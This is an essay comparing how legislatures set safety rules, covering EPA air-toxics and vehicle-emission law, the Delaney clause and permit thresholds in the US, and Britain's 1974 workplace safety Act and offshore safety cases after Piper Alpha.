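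The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. Under a settlement, the EPA proposed tighter limits in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985. It said that some of the costs were unreasonable and that no control technology had consistently done much better than the existing standard required. NRDC challenged the withdrawal.

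In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), eleven judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both sides' positions. NRDC argued that the EPA had to ban emissions of any pollutant without a proven safe level. The judges replied that Congress had dropped a similar ban from the Senate's bill in 1970 and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The EPA argued that the best available controls were enough whenever the cost of going further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Its lawyer accepted at the hearing that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit at 99 if nothing lower was feasible. The judges concluded that the agency had based its decision on feasibility instead of health.

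They required two steps instead. The EPA first had to decide what level of emissions posed an acceptable risk, looking only at health. It could then consider cost and feasibility in deciding how much lower to set the limit to provide the ample margin of safety. If it found no level above zero acceptable, the limit had to be zero.

The ruling made zero emissions much less likely, but it also required the agency to announce how much cancer risk it found acceptable, which it had avoided doing for years. For benzene, the EPA proposed four different values for acceptable risk (Travis 1988). In 1989 it settled on a general upper limit of about a one-in-ten-thousand lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person.

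### A list, a formula and a fallback rule

Congress had already tried a short list in 1977, when it ordered the EPA to decide within a year whether arsenic, cadmium and polycyclic organic matter (compounds that form when fuel burns) were hazardous, and within two years whether radioactive pollutants were. The agency listed and regulated none of the four by the legal deadlines. Graham took this as evidence against listing by Congress, and warned that a longer list would lock in priorities that ought to change with the science. He wanted the EPA to be able to weigh costs and benefits. But the 1977 list had left the old safety standard in place, so the EPA had to make decisions that were no easier than before.

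The 1990 amendments changed the standard as well as the list. They named 190 pollutants by one official count, though 189 is the usual figure. The EPA had to group the plants that emitted them by industry and set limits for each industry based on what the best plants already achieved. The first standards were due by 1992 and all of them by November 2000. The limits applied to "major sources", which are generally sites that emit at least ten tons a year of one listed pollutant or twenty-five tons of several combined, according to the text reproduced in AirKnowledge's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Handout*.

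In an industry with thirty or more plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent of those for which the EPA has data. Suppose that fifty plants make a certain glue and the EPA has data for all of them, so the best 12 per cent are six plants. If those six emit 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 kilograms of a solvent per tonne of glue, their average is 0.4, and no plant may emit more than that. A plant that emits 3 kilograms per tonne must cut its emissions by about 87 per cent, and two of the six best performers must also improve. A new plant must match the best existing one, at 0.2 kilograms per tonne. In an industry with fewer than thirty plants, the EPA averages the best five instead.

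The EPA cannot use cost to justify relaxing this minimum, though it must consider cost before setting a stricter standard. It also does not have to decide whether 0.4 kilograms is safe. The amendments are close to the law Schoenbrod had imagined, in which firms must use the best controls already in use in their industry. But the agency still sets the numbers, so this is delegated specification under a narrow formula, not a pure rule-based statute.

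Congress also added a fallback rule. If the EPA was eighteen months late with the standard for an industry, each major plant in it had to apply for a permit. The permitting authority, usually the state, would then set that plant's limits at the level a timely standard would have required. Firms would face unpredictable limits and states would have to repeat the EPA's analysis for each plant, so both had a reason to press the agency to issue the standard on time.

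### Late standards and cleaner factories

The EPA issued 96 standards between 1993 and 2004, covering all 158 industrial categories it had identified. It met the deadline for only four, according to *Clean Air Act* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Standards for another 23 categories were up to a year late, those for 68 were one to two years late, and those for 63 were more than two years late. EPA officials blamed missing data and the complexity of the plants. Missed deadlines led to lawsuits, and senior officials told GAO that court-ordered dates then largely determined what the programme worked on.

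In 2002 the fallback date arrived for dozens of industries that still had no standard. The EPA changed its procedure so that firms had to file only a brief notice and could send the full application two years later. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the change, and in a settlement the EPA tied the full applications to a new timetable for finishing the standards. The EPA finished the standards in 2004, so states probably wrote few case-by-case limits in the first round, if any. Although the EPA worked around the fallback, the threat of it may still have hurried the agency.

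Courts struck down some of the standards, though probably not many. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had reviewed only 8 per cent of 90 air toxics rules, or about seven. A single loss could delay regulation for years. The EPA issued its standard for industrial boilers in 2004, four years late. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2007, along with the one for brick kilns, and the EPA did not replace the boiler standard until 2011.

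The old safety goal remained as a second stage. Eight years after setting each standard, the EPA had to assess the remaining risk. If the most exposed people still faced a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, it had to consider whether stricter limits were necessary to provide an ample margin of safety. By April 2006, twenty-one of these reviews were due, and the agency had finished five, all late. In 2017, federal judges were still setting deadlines for overdue reviews in about thirty industries.

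Total emissions of listed pollutants fell from an estimated 7.1 million tons in the inventory for 1993, which used much data from 1990, to 4.6 million in 2002. Multiplying GAO's totals by its percentages for each type of source gives the following rough breakdown.

| Source | 1993 (million tons) | 2002 (million tons) | Fall | Standards under the toxics programme by April 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
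| Major industrial plants | 1.9 | 0.9 | About a half | All 158 categories |
| Small sites, such as dry cleaners | 1.7 | 1.4 | About a fifth | 16 of 70 categories |
| Cars and other mobile sources | 3.3 | 1.9 | About two-fifths | One initial rule, with a second only proposed |

Emissions fell most at major plants, as expected if the standards worked. But the toxics programme had done little about vehicles, and their emissions fell almost as sharply, which officials credited to other rules on fuels and engines. Some of the fall at plants may have come from other programmes or from economic change. The EPA's inspector general had said the agency needed better methods for estimating emissions. Tons are also a poor measure of risk, since a small amount of one pollutant can be more dangerous than a large amount of another. GAO found no reliable data on how far the standards had reduced illness.

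### Exemptions and repeals

Since 2025 the federal government has tried to loosen several of these standards. Environmental Forum's *Rupturing the Air* (2025), a critical commentary, describes a list of air standards that the EPA said on 12 March of that year it would reconsider. Section 112 lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations from limits that the EPA had tightened in 2024. In July he granted similar exemptions to chemical plants, facilities that sterilise medical equipment and processors of iron ore.

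In June 2025 Congress overturned a 2024 rule that had stopped certain large plants from leaving the strict regime by cutting their emissions below the major-source threshold. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2024 amendments for coal-fired power stations, leaving the earlier limits on them in force. The 1990 text did not prevent any of this, but it meant officials had to name the plants they exempted or go through a public procedure. Before 1990, the EPA could avoid regulating an industry by not listing what it emitted.

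### What else changed around 1990

The EPA regulated seven pollutants in twenty years and then issued 96 standards in about eleven, but the form of the statute was not the only difference. The 1987 ruling had already rejected the zero-emissions reading, so nobody knows how many pollutants the EPA would have listed under the old text without that threat. Political support had also grown. After the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, Congress made American factories report their toxic releases, and the first figures ran to billions of pounds. Environmental groups had become more willing to compromise. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written sixteen years after the Act, describes them as seeking the listing of many pollutants in exchange for accepting technology-based limits. Congress could write its formula partly because this bargain was available.

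Comparisons within the 1990 law avoid some of these problems, since the same agency was working in the same political climate. The EPA was again much slower where Congress left it the difficult judgment about risk. It completed all the standards that followed the formula, but fewer than a quarter of the risk reviews that had fallen due by 2006. Congress also made one large exception to the formula, for coal-fired power stations. The EPA had to study the danger from them and regulate only if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and it did not issue limits on their toxic emissions until December 2011.

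The small sites help test this conclusion. Congress set the same deadline of November 2000 for them and let the EPA require only generally available controls, yet by 2006 the agency had covered just 16 of 70 categories. This may be partly because the fallback rule did not apply to small sites, but they were also numerous and hard to find, and the agency thought the large plants posed the greater risk. Money was also short. Air toxics' share of the EPA's spending on clean air fell from 18 or 19 per cent between 2000 and 2003 to 12 per cent in 2005.

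The best explanation for the difference is that Congress gave the agency a question it could answer. Finding out what the cleanest glue factories emit takes effort, but the agency can do it without deciding how many cancers are acceptable. However, meeting the standards showed only that a plant had caught up with the best in its industry, so the people living nearby could still be unsafe.

Graham's worry about a fixed list also proved justified. The amendments required the EPA to review the list periodically, but officials said they lacked the resources and waited for petitions instead. By 2006 the agency had removed three chemicals and added none, although a 2004 study that screened 1,086 chemicals had found 44 that deserved further consideration. The first addition, a solvent called 1-bromopropane, came in 2022.

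## When Congress wrote the details itself

The 1990 formula for toxic pollutants still left the EPA to calculate each limit. In other laws, Congress has written the percentage, ban, date or tonnage into the statute itself. Such a law does not have to wait for an agency to fill in the details, as section 112 did for most of twenty years. But Congress may get a detail wrong, or the details may become outdated.

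### Ninety per cent off car exhausts

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered car manufacturers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel, which helps to form smog) by 90 per cent between the 1970 and 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent between the 1971 and 1976 models. In 1972 the manufacturers asked for the one-year extension that the Act allowed, and the EPA refused because they had not shown that compliance was infeasible. The D.C. Circuit overturned the refusal in 1973, ruling in essence that until somebody produced a compliant car, the EPA had to show that manufacturers could build one. Schoenbrod found no support for this in the Act's text. He thought the judges had decided, as a matter of policy, that Congress could not have seriously meant to leave that burden on the industry.

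The EPA then granted the extra year and set interim limits. In 1974 Congress moved the deadlines for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons to 1977 and the deadline for nitrogen oxides to 1978. In 1975 the EPA used a power in the new law to extend the 1977 deadlines by another year. By 1976 it was clear that manufacturers would miss the 1978 deadline as well.

From the 1975 models onwards, most new American cars had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust in which metals such as platinum help to turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, stresses that the Act set emission limits and a test for them but did not prescribe a device, so the companies could develop or license whatever worked. In her account, they were unlikely to have tackled emissions without regulation,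 but later the engineering was no longer driven by regulation alone. By the 1980s engineers were using computers to control combustion, which nobody had expected when Congress passed the Act. Her view of what the companies would have done without regulation is a historian's judgment, since nobody can observe the American car industry of the 1970s without the Act.

Schoenbrod doubted that Congress ever meant to apply the 90 per cent figure, because Congress "was not about to shut down Detroit". The 1977 limits, which he did count as true rules, were a compromise, and manufacturers generally met them. New cars emitted 96 per cent less of two pollutants than cars made before 1968, and 76 per cent less of a third. The controls worked less well on the road than in prototypes, partly because there was no inspection programme. Some drivers also damaged the controls by using leaded petrol when unleaded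 was hard to find.

His distinction explains why manufacturers complied after 1977, but not the invention of the converter, which came while the unrealistic 1970 figure was still law. The threat of the 90 per cent cut may have prompted the invention, even though few people believed Congress would carry it out.

### Permits for places with clean air

The 1970 Act left unclear whether places with cleaner air than the national standards required could let it get worse. In 1972 the Sierra Club won a ruling that they could not, and in 1974 the EPA designed a programme to prevent "significant deterioration". Industry, environmental groups and the states all disliked the programme, so none of them wanted Congress simply to hand the matter back to the agency. In 1977 Congress wrote its own version in great detail.

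Anyone building or enlarging a major plant in a clean area now needed a permit and had to install the best available pollution controls. Congress also limited how much the air could worsen. In most of the country, the annual average level of sulphur dioxide could rise by no more than 20 micrograms per cubic metre above a baseline. An area that started at 50 could therefore rise only to 70, even though the national standard allowed 80.

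Lawmakers often write detail like this to keep decisions away from unelected officials and judges. In *Detail and Delegation*, a 1990 study of the programme, the law professor Oren argues that it can instead leave them more to decide. Oren had worked on clean air as a congressional aide, and his article grew out of work for an EPA task force, so he had first-hand knowledge of the subject but was not a neutral observer.

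He traces many of the programme's faults to how Congress passed it. Carmakers needed relief before production of the 1978 models began, and the programme's supporters made sure the same bill contained both that relief and the programme. This got a controversial measure through but left lawmakers and their staff little time to examine it. The EPA, which would have to run the programme, had almost no part in drafting it. President Ford's administration opposed the programme and let the agency disagree in public, so the agency could not offer Congress the administration's support in return for changes.

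The first error came to light within weeks. One section applied the new requirements to any plant on which construction began after 7 August 1977, but another kept the EPA's old programme in force until each state had revised its plan, which could take years. The same contradiction had appeared in a bill that failed in 1976, and nobody had resolved it in the ten months before the new law passed. Congress passed ninety technical corrections that November, but its leaders had to leave this one out to get the rest through, because power stations now depended on the answer. The EPA chose a compromise date, and in 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld it because the two sections could not be reconciled. Oren observes that the agency ended up where it would have been if Congress had not addressed the question.

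The EPA's old programme had counted growth in pollution against every area's allowance from 1 January 1975. In the dispute over this "baseline date", Congress chose instead to start counting in each area when someone first applied for a permit there. This had made some sense in the Senate's bill, where only plants with permits used up the allowance. But the final law counted all growth, including growth from projects too small to need a permit.

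In Oren's example, two areas are each allowed 20 micrograms of added pollution. In both, small projects add 5 micrograms between 1977 and 1990, and an identical new power station adds 7. If the power station applies for a permit in 1977 in one area, all 12 micrograms count and 8 remain. If it applies in 1990 in the other, only 7 count and 13 remain, although the air has worsened by the same amount. The EPA tried to start counting from 7 August 1977 in every area, which would have been fairer and simpler to run. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in 1979 because the statute's definition was clear, and the agency could resolve a contradiction in the text but could not correct a plain mistake.

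A third dispute concerned which plants were large enough to need a permit. Congress set the threshold at 100 tons a year of a pollutant for plants in twenty-eight listed industries and 250 tons for others, measured by a plant's "potential to emit". Suppose a factory would release 1,000 tons of dust without filters and 40 tons with them. The EPA would have counted the 1,000 tons and required a permit. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to take the filters into account, which exempted many plants from the programme. Oren lists this among the issues on which the court took a narrow view of the agency's discretion. He thinks the statute's intricacy led judges to settle policy disputes beyond their expertise as if they were questions of wording.

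The exemptions Congress wrote for particular projects achieved little. Senator Henry Jackson obtained a provision to help a Montana power station that would supply his state of Washington, but the EPA ruled that the station needed a permit anyway. Backers of a coal-fired plant in Utah won a clause allowing it to seek a variance from the limits in a nearby national park. The plant failed to get the variance and had to move. An exemption for some small expansions had little effect, partly because the D.C. Circuit read it narrowly.

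The court tried to give the EPA some flexibility by letting it disregard trivial increases in pollution and, in extreme cases, argue that it could not administer the text as written. Oren found that every such attempt conflicted with either the rest of the scheme or the practical demands of running it. By 1990 Congress had not amended the programme since the technical corrections, and some challenges to the EPA's regulations were still unresolved.

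### The ban on additives that cause cancer

The Delaney clause is a much simpler rule. Congress added it in 1958 to the food additives law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. It forbids the FDA to approve an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress soon applied similar bans to colourings and livestock drugs. The FDA must judge whether the tests are sound, but it may not consider how much of the substance people eat or whether the benefit is worth the risk.

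Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and laboratories tested many more substances on animals, so the same words applied to more and more products. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Many people, including diabetics, depended on saccharin, and the rule became really unpopular for the first time. Within months Congress in effect suspended its own rule, blocking the ban and requiring a warning label instead.

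For less famous substances, officials tried to create an exemption themselves. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics although they had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other, and argued that Congress could not have meant to ban dyes that posed so little risk. In October 1987 the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were tiny but ruled that the text of the ban allowed no exception. Three months earlier, in the vinyl chloride case, the same court had interpreted the word "safe" to allow a tolerable risk.

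The EPA had a similar problem with pesticides. It could weigh risks against benefits when setting limits for residues on raw crops, but if processing concentrated a residue, the law could treat it as an additive and the ban applied. A residue might be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato paste. Older pesticides, approved before modern cancer tests, could also stay on sale while the EPA had to refuse a newer one that was safer overall. In 1988 the agency decided to allow residues with a negligible risk, but in 1992 another federal appeals court struck down that policy.

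In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and replaced the rule for them with a goal. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue in raw or processed food will do no harm. No member of the House voted against the change. The clause still covers other additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

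The clause prevented officials from quietly weakening the standard. But the agencies' own estimates put the risks in the disputed cases very low, so its benefit to health was probably small too.

### A hundred tons of carbon dioxide

The permit thresholds that Congress set in 1977 caused a larger problem more than thirty years later. After the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases fall within the Act's definition of an air pollutant, the EPA limited emissions of them from new cars, starting in January 2011. The clean-air programme required a permit for any plant that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", and since 1978 the EPA had read this as any pollutant regulated under the Act. Its limits on cars therefore brought carbon dioxide into the permit programme. Congress had added a separate system of operating permits in 1990, with a threshold of 100 tons.

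It takes a large factory to emit 250 tons of dust or sulphur dioxide, but the heating boiler in a big office building could emit that much carbon dioxide. Oakes (2014), in *Questioning the Use of Structure To Interpret Statutory Intent*, cites the EPA's estimate that officials would have to process almost 82,000 permit applications a year, compared with at most 800 before. The agency decided to start with the largest emitters and set thresholds for greenhouse gases at 75,000 or 100,000 tons, at least 300 times the numbers in the statute.

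The Supreme Court rejected the new numbers in June 2014, ruling that an agency may not rewrite a statute's terms. It also held that "air pollutant" has a narrower meaning in the permit programmes than elsewhere in the Act, so greenhouse gases alone cannot trigger the need for a permit, and the EPA did not have to apply the old numbers to them. A plant that already needs a permit because of another pollutant must still account for its greenhouse gases. According to Oakes, this let the EPA regulate 97 per cent of the emissions it had wanted to cover, since most of the largest emitters needed permits anyway.

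Oakes, writing in a personal capacity, was a lawyer who defended environmental rules at the Justice Department. He thought the result was good for the EPA but the reasoning was poor. He argued that if only Congress may correct an unworkable number, the Court should have enforced the number and left Congress to deal with the consequences. Instead, the Court chose one possible fix over others, such as Justice Breyer's proposal to narrow the meaning of "major emitting facility". Oakes thought the agency was better placed to choose among them because it understood the practical effects.

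His criticism is strong on who should decide. According to Schoenbrod, an interpreter looks for the choice lawmakers already made, but the Congress of 1977 had made no choice about carbon dioxide permits for office buildings. Still, enforcing the literal text would have been a harsh way to prompt Congress, because the burden would have fallen on applicants and permit offices while they waited for Congress to act.

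### Schoenbrod's case for legislated rules

Schoenbrod wanted Congress to write only some of the rules that the EPA wrote. Under his plan, Congress might have started in 1970 with limits for new cars, power plants and other industrial boilers, then added other industries in later years. A rule could cap emissions per mile driven or per unit of energy, or tax each gram emitted. The EPA would propose rules to Congress, interpret and enforce them, and issue emergency orders when it discovered an acute danger. States could regulate the rest. He calculated that power plants, other large fuel burners and motor vehicles produced more than 80% of the carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and lead, and almost half of the hydrocarbons and particles.

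He expected three benefits. Lawmakers would have to settle the conflict between health and cost before the vote, when public pressure was greatest. They would have to answer for the costs as well as the promises. Because the limits would be general, firms would have less hope of getting special treatment by resisting.

The clean-air permit programme is not what he had in mind. He complained that the 1977 amendments had made the Act about three times as long by adding layers of procedure. Oren's findings therefore count mainly against writing an agency's procedures into law, and less against a short list of emission limits. But a legislature that sets out to write rules may still produce something like the permit programme, because each group it needs for a majority asks for its own clause.

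The usual objection, that Congress lacks the expertise to write detailed rules, has some force. Schoenbrod answers that science settles only part of the question, and that the rest is a judgment about who should pay for how much safety. An agency has to justify its numbers to a court, whereas Congress can choose a number as a fair compromise. The 1977 car limits support him, since Congress reached them by bargaining and they worked. In the permit programme, however, Congress didn't know enough about how permits are issued, and the EPA, which did, contributed little. Lawmakers could partly meet the objection by having the agency check a draft.

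He is less convincing about time. He points out that goal-based statutes also take up Congress's time, since House members spent eighty-five days on detailed drafting of the clean air amendments in 1976 and 1977. But those sessions also produced the baseline date, and lawmakers still did not notice that two sections of the bill conflicted.

Economists object that a uniform limit is inefficient because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Schoenbrod replies that Congress could tax emissions or let firms trade the right to emit, and that an agency's case-by-case decisions also have large costs. None of the four laws used a tax or a trading scheme, but the sulphur trading programme that Congress added in 1990 suggests he was right about trading. A single limit suited cars, which are much alike, but a uniform rule works less well where sources differ. Applying the permit thresholds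 literally would have meant about a hundred times more applications, most of them from minor emitters.

The four cases count against his view of how quickly Congress responds to new information. He thought Congress might need a year or two to change a rule, compared with several years for the EPA and the states to revise a standard and all the plans based on it. Congress did act quickly on car limits, in 1974 and 1977, and on saccharin, but each time a deadline was approaching and a large industry or millions of consumers stood to lose. Without that kind of pressure, it was slow. It took thirty-eight years to remove pesticides from the Delaney clause, including nine after the ruling on the dyes. It did not change the baseline date, and it did not adjust the permit thresholds for greenhouse gases before the Supreme Court stepped in.

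The last major objection is that lawmakers cannot force new technology, because the industry knows best what is possible and has reason to understate it. Schoenbrod would set limits somewhat ahead of current practice and tax firms that miss them, which would give firms a reason to innovate without threatening closures that nobody believes will happen. The car industry's record shows that a numerical limit in a statute can push firms to develop technology. It also suggests that this can work even when lawmakers are willing to extend the deadline, though repeated extensions taught manufacturers that they could survive missing one.

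### Which details aged worst

The permit thresholds aged worst of the four. Congress chose 100 and 250 tons to separate large plants from small ones, which worked reasonably well for the pollutants it had in mind but not once the law covered a gas that nearly every boiler emits in bulk. A threshold that stands in for something else, such as size or danger, can fail even if no one breaks the law or changes its text. The computing thresholds in AI laws carry the same risk.

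The Delaney clause became outdated more slowly, because its effect depended on what scientists could detect. Each improvement in testing made the law stricter without a vote in Congress. Because the ban was absolute, officials and judges also could not lawfully treat a trivial danger differently from a serious one. The fixed list of toxic pollutants became too lenient instead, because it left out chemicals that later research found worrying.

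The effective dates and the baseline definition were wrong from the start rather than becoming outdated. They depended on other clauses, so a change to one part of the bill left another part with no purpose.

The car limits of 1977 held up best. They applied to a single product from a few manufacturers, officials could measure compliance with a standard test, and engineers were free to replace the catalytic converter with something better. Congress could also tighten the limits without redesigning the system around them, as it did in 1990.

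## Safety goals placed on firms: Britain and New Zealand

Britain's 1974 workplace safety law places the goal on the firm, whereas the American clean air laws mostly placed it on an agency. Employers must keep workers reasonably safe even if no one in government has considered the machines their workers use, and inspectors can enforce this duty before a regulator writes detailed rules. New Zealand placed a similar goal on builders in the early 1990s, with much worse results.

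### Too much law

Around 1970, about 1,000 people a year died at work in Britain and half a million were injured, according to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022). In 1970 the government appointed a committee to review the whole system of workplace safety. Its chairman, Lord Robens, ran the National Coal Board. He was a controversial choice because a tribunal had severely criticised him and the Board over the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when a coal tip slid onto a Welsh village school.

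The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), complained first that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and in England five government departments and seven inspectorates applied them. Yet about five million workers, including those in hospitals and schools, had no statutory protection. Some regulations were obsolete, such as a 1903 set on cutting files by hand and a 1921 set on a disused method of making lead compounds. New regulations took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen.

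The committee also thought the rules focused on the wrong problems. Most dealt with physical things such as machine guards and lighting, but about four-fifths of reported factory accidents came from simple causes such as falls and handling materials. Perhaps one in six of these common accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. The committee concluded that the mass of rules led people to see safety as the government's job, and that industry needed "a more effectively self-regulating system".

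This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rule that works prevents the accidents it covers, and those that remain will mostly be of other kinds. The committee's own figures show that the death rate in factories fell from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, while the number of rules was growing. Ashton quotes the historian Chris Sirrs, who found that the committee relied heavily on the views of the department that sponsored it. The committee quickly dismissed the trade unions' request for more inspectors and higher fines. Still, inspection alone could not have reached most workplaces. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, one speaker cited the chief inspector's remark that he had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about one for every 310.

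### What the 1974 Act requires

Parliament adopted the committee's approach in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to members of the public whom their work may affect. Anyone who designs, makes or supplies equipment for use at work must make it safe to the same standard and do the testing this requires.

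By Schoenbrod's test this is a goal, since nobody can tell from the words whether a particular saw needs a guard. But an inspector who finds a dangerous saw can act without a regulation on saws. The inspector can order the employer to fix it by a set date, stop its use immediately if there is a risk of serious injury, or prosecute. The Robens committee proposed the first two powers because it had found prosecution too slow to fix a known danger.

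The important words are "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of the Act, explains in its guide for inspectors, *Proving the offence*, that "practicable" alone would be stricter, requiring a firm to do whatever current knowledge made possible, regardless of cost. "Reasonably" lets the firm weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. In the passage that HSE quotes, the judge said the owner could forgo a precaution only if the sacrifice outweighed the risk and there was "a gross disproportion between them". A firm must therefore still take a precaution when the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the benefit. British firms and officials can openly discuss this trade-off between safety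 and cost, which the EPA had to conceal when it set health standards for air.

The Act also reverses part of the usual burden of proof. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that, for example, the defendant was an employer and exposed workers to a risk. Under section 40, the defendant must then prove, though only on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. When an MP asked in 1975 for the burden to go back to the prosecution, the minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The Court of Appeal upheld the arrangement in 2002. HSE nevertheless advises prosecutors to bring their own evidence of what the firm could have done.

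The burden of proof matters because the firm knows its plant better than anyone else. The D.C. Circuit's 1973 ruling on car emissions favoured the manufacturers because it put the burden on the EPA, which knew less than they did. In a British safety prosecution, a firm that has never looked for a better precaution will find it hard to prove that none existed.

### Codes that fill in the detail

Firms, especially small ones, need more guidance than "reasonably practicable" gives them. The 1974 Act lets HSE approve codes of practice, written by its own staff or by others, after consultation and with a minister's consent. Breaking a code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors prove that a firm did not follow a relevant part of one, the court must treat that point as proved unless the firm shows that it met the legal duty in some other way.

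Suppose a British code calls for hotels to test the water in their cooling towers every week for the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, and one hotel tests monthly. If guests fall ill, the hotel cannot simply argue that monthly tests were good enough for a business of its size. It can escape conviction by showing that it used a method that worked at least as well, such as an automatic system that dosed the water with disinfectant. The code thus creates something close to a presumption of guilt for a firm that departs from it, whereas European harmonised standards protect firms that follow them.

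The codes put back much of the detail that the Robens committee complained about, but in a form that is easier to change. HSE can revise a code without going to Parliament, and a firm with a better method can use it without waiting for a revision.

Employee deaths at work have fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1974. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the rate was already declining and many people moved from mines and heavy industry into offices and shops. The record shows that a broad duty on firms can work across a whole economy, but not how much of the improvement the duty caused.

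### How large a disproportion is gross

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will run for another 25 years. HSE values the casualties of one explosion as follows, in 2003 prices.

| Casualties | Number | Value of each (£) | Total (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 1,336,800 | 26,736,000 |
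| Permanently incapacitating injuries | 40 | 207,200 | 8,288,000 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | 20,500 | 2,050,000 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | 300 | 60,000 |
| All | | | 37,134,000 |

Over 25 years the chance of an explosion is about 1 in 4,000, so eliminating it is worth £37,134,000 divided by 4,000, or about £9,283. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any precaution that cost more. Under the British test the firm must multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor, which HSE suggests can be up to about 10 for an accident this severe. The firm might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk. If a new shutdown system would remove it for £60,000, the firm must install it, but if the system costs £400,000, the firm can probably refuse.

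The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the ceiling rises to about £930,000, and the £400,000 system becomes compulsory. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it expects firms to test how much their answer depends on those inputs.

The factor is also a matter of judgment, since HSE has no formula for it and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Its nuclear inspectors started from factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE therefore does not let a firm use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. In most cases the inspector first asks whether the firm follows good practice, and the calculation matters mainly where none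 has been established.

### Piper Alpha

The 1974 Act applied to North Sea oil platforms from 1977, but the Department of Energy inspected them, largely against detailed regulations on matters such as structure and firefighting equipment. On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, a platform run by Occidental, took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed, the night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, started the first one, and the escaping gas exploded. Neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil and gas towards the fire, and the pipelines connecting them burst. The explosions and fire killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for a rescue that could not reach them.

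Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the system for telling one shift about another's unfinished work had broken down and that managers had not prepared for a major fire. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the disaster, but Cullen judged the inspection too superficial to test the platform's safety. Occidental had a legal duty to keep its workers reasonably safe, but nobody had made the company show how it would do so, and there were too few inspectors, with too little expertise, to find out.

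Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved offshore safety to HSE, whose staff had no part in promoting oil production, and over the next few years replaced many of the detailed regulations with goals. It also required every operator to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to run. The idea predated Cullen. Nuclear operators had long had to justify the safety of their plants to a licensing inspectorate, and large chemical sites had needed a similar report since 1984, under rules that followed an accidental release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. AI researchers have since borrowed the idea of a safety case for advanced models.

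### What an operator has to show

Under the regulations of 1992 and their successors, the operator describes the installation, the people on it, and the wells and pipelines connected to it. It identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a blowout or a collision with a ship. For each hazard, it estimates the risk and sets out the measures that reduce that risk to as low as reasonably practicable. It must also show that the crew could survive in a refuge long enough to escape, and that its managers have a working system for controlling contractors, maintenance and changes to the plant. The operator must consult the workers' safety representatives as it prepares the safety case.

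HSE's specialists, who include engineers and experts on fire and explosions, then assess the document. They question the operator, ask for more evidence and may require changes. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with how the operator identifies and controls its risks. It does not certify that the installation is safe, and the legal duty stays with the operator.

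Once the regulator accepts a case, the operator must follow the arrangements described in it and commits an offence if it doesn't. Inspectors can go offshore and compare the platform with the document. The operator needs fresh acceptance for any major change. Operators at first had to resubmit the case every three years, but since 2005 they have had to review it thoroughly at least every five years. Section 40's reversed burden of proof applies to the current regulations, which date from 2015.

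A safety case delegates specification to the firm, which turns the goal into requirements for one installation. The regulator then decides whether those requirements are adequate. This avoids the problem that slowed the EPA, which had to write limits for whole industries from outside. But the requirements are only as good as the firm's analysis and the regulator's ability to challenge it.

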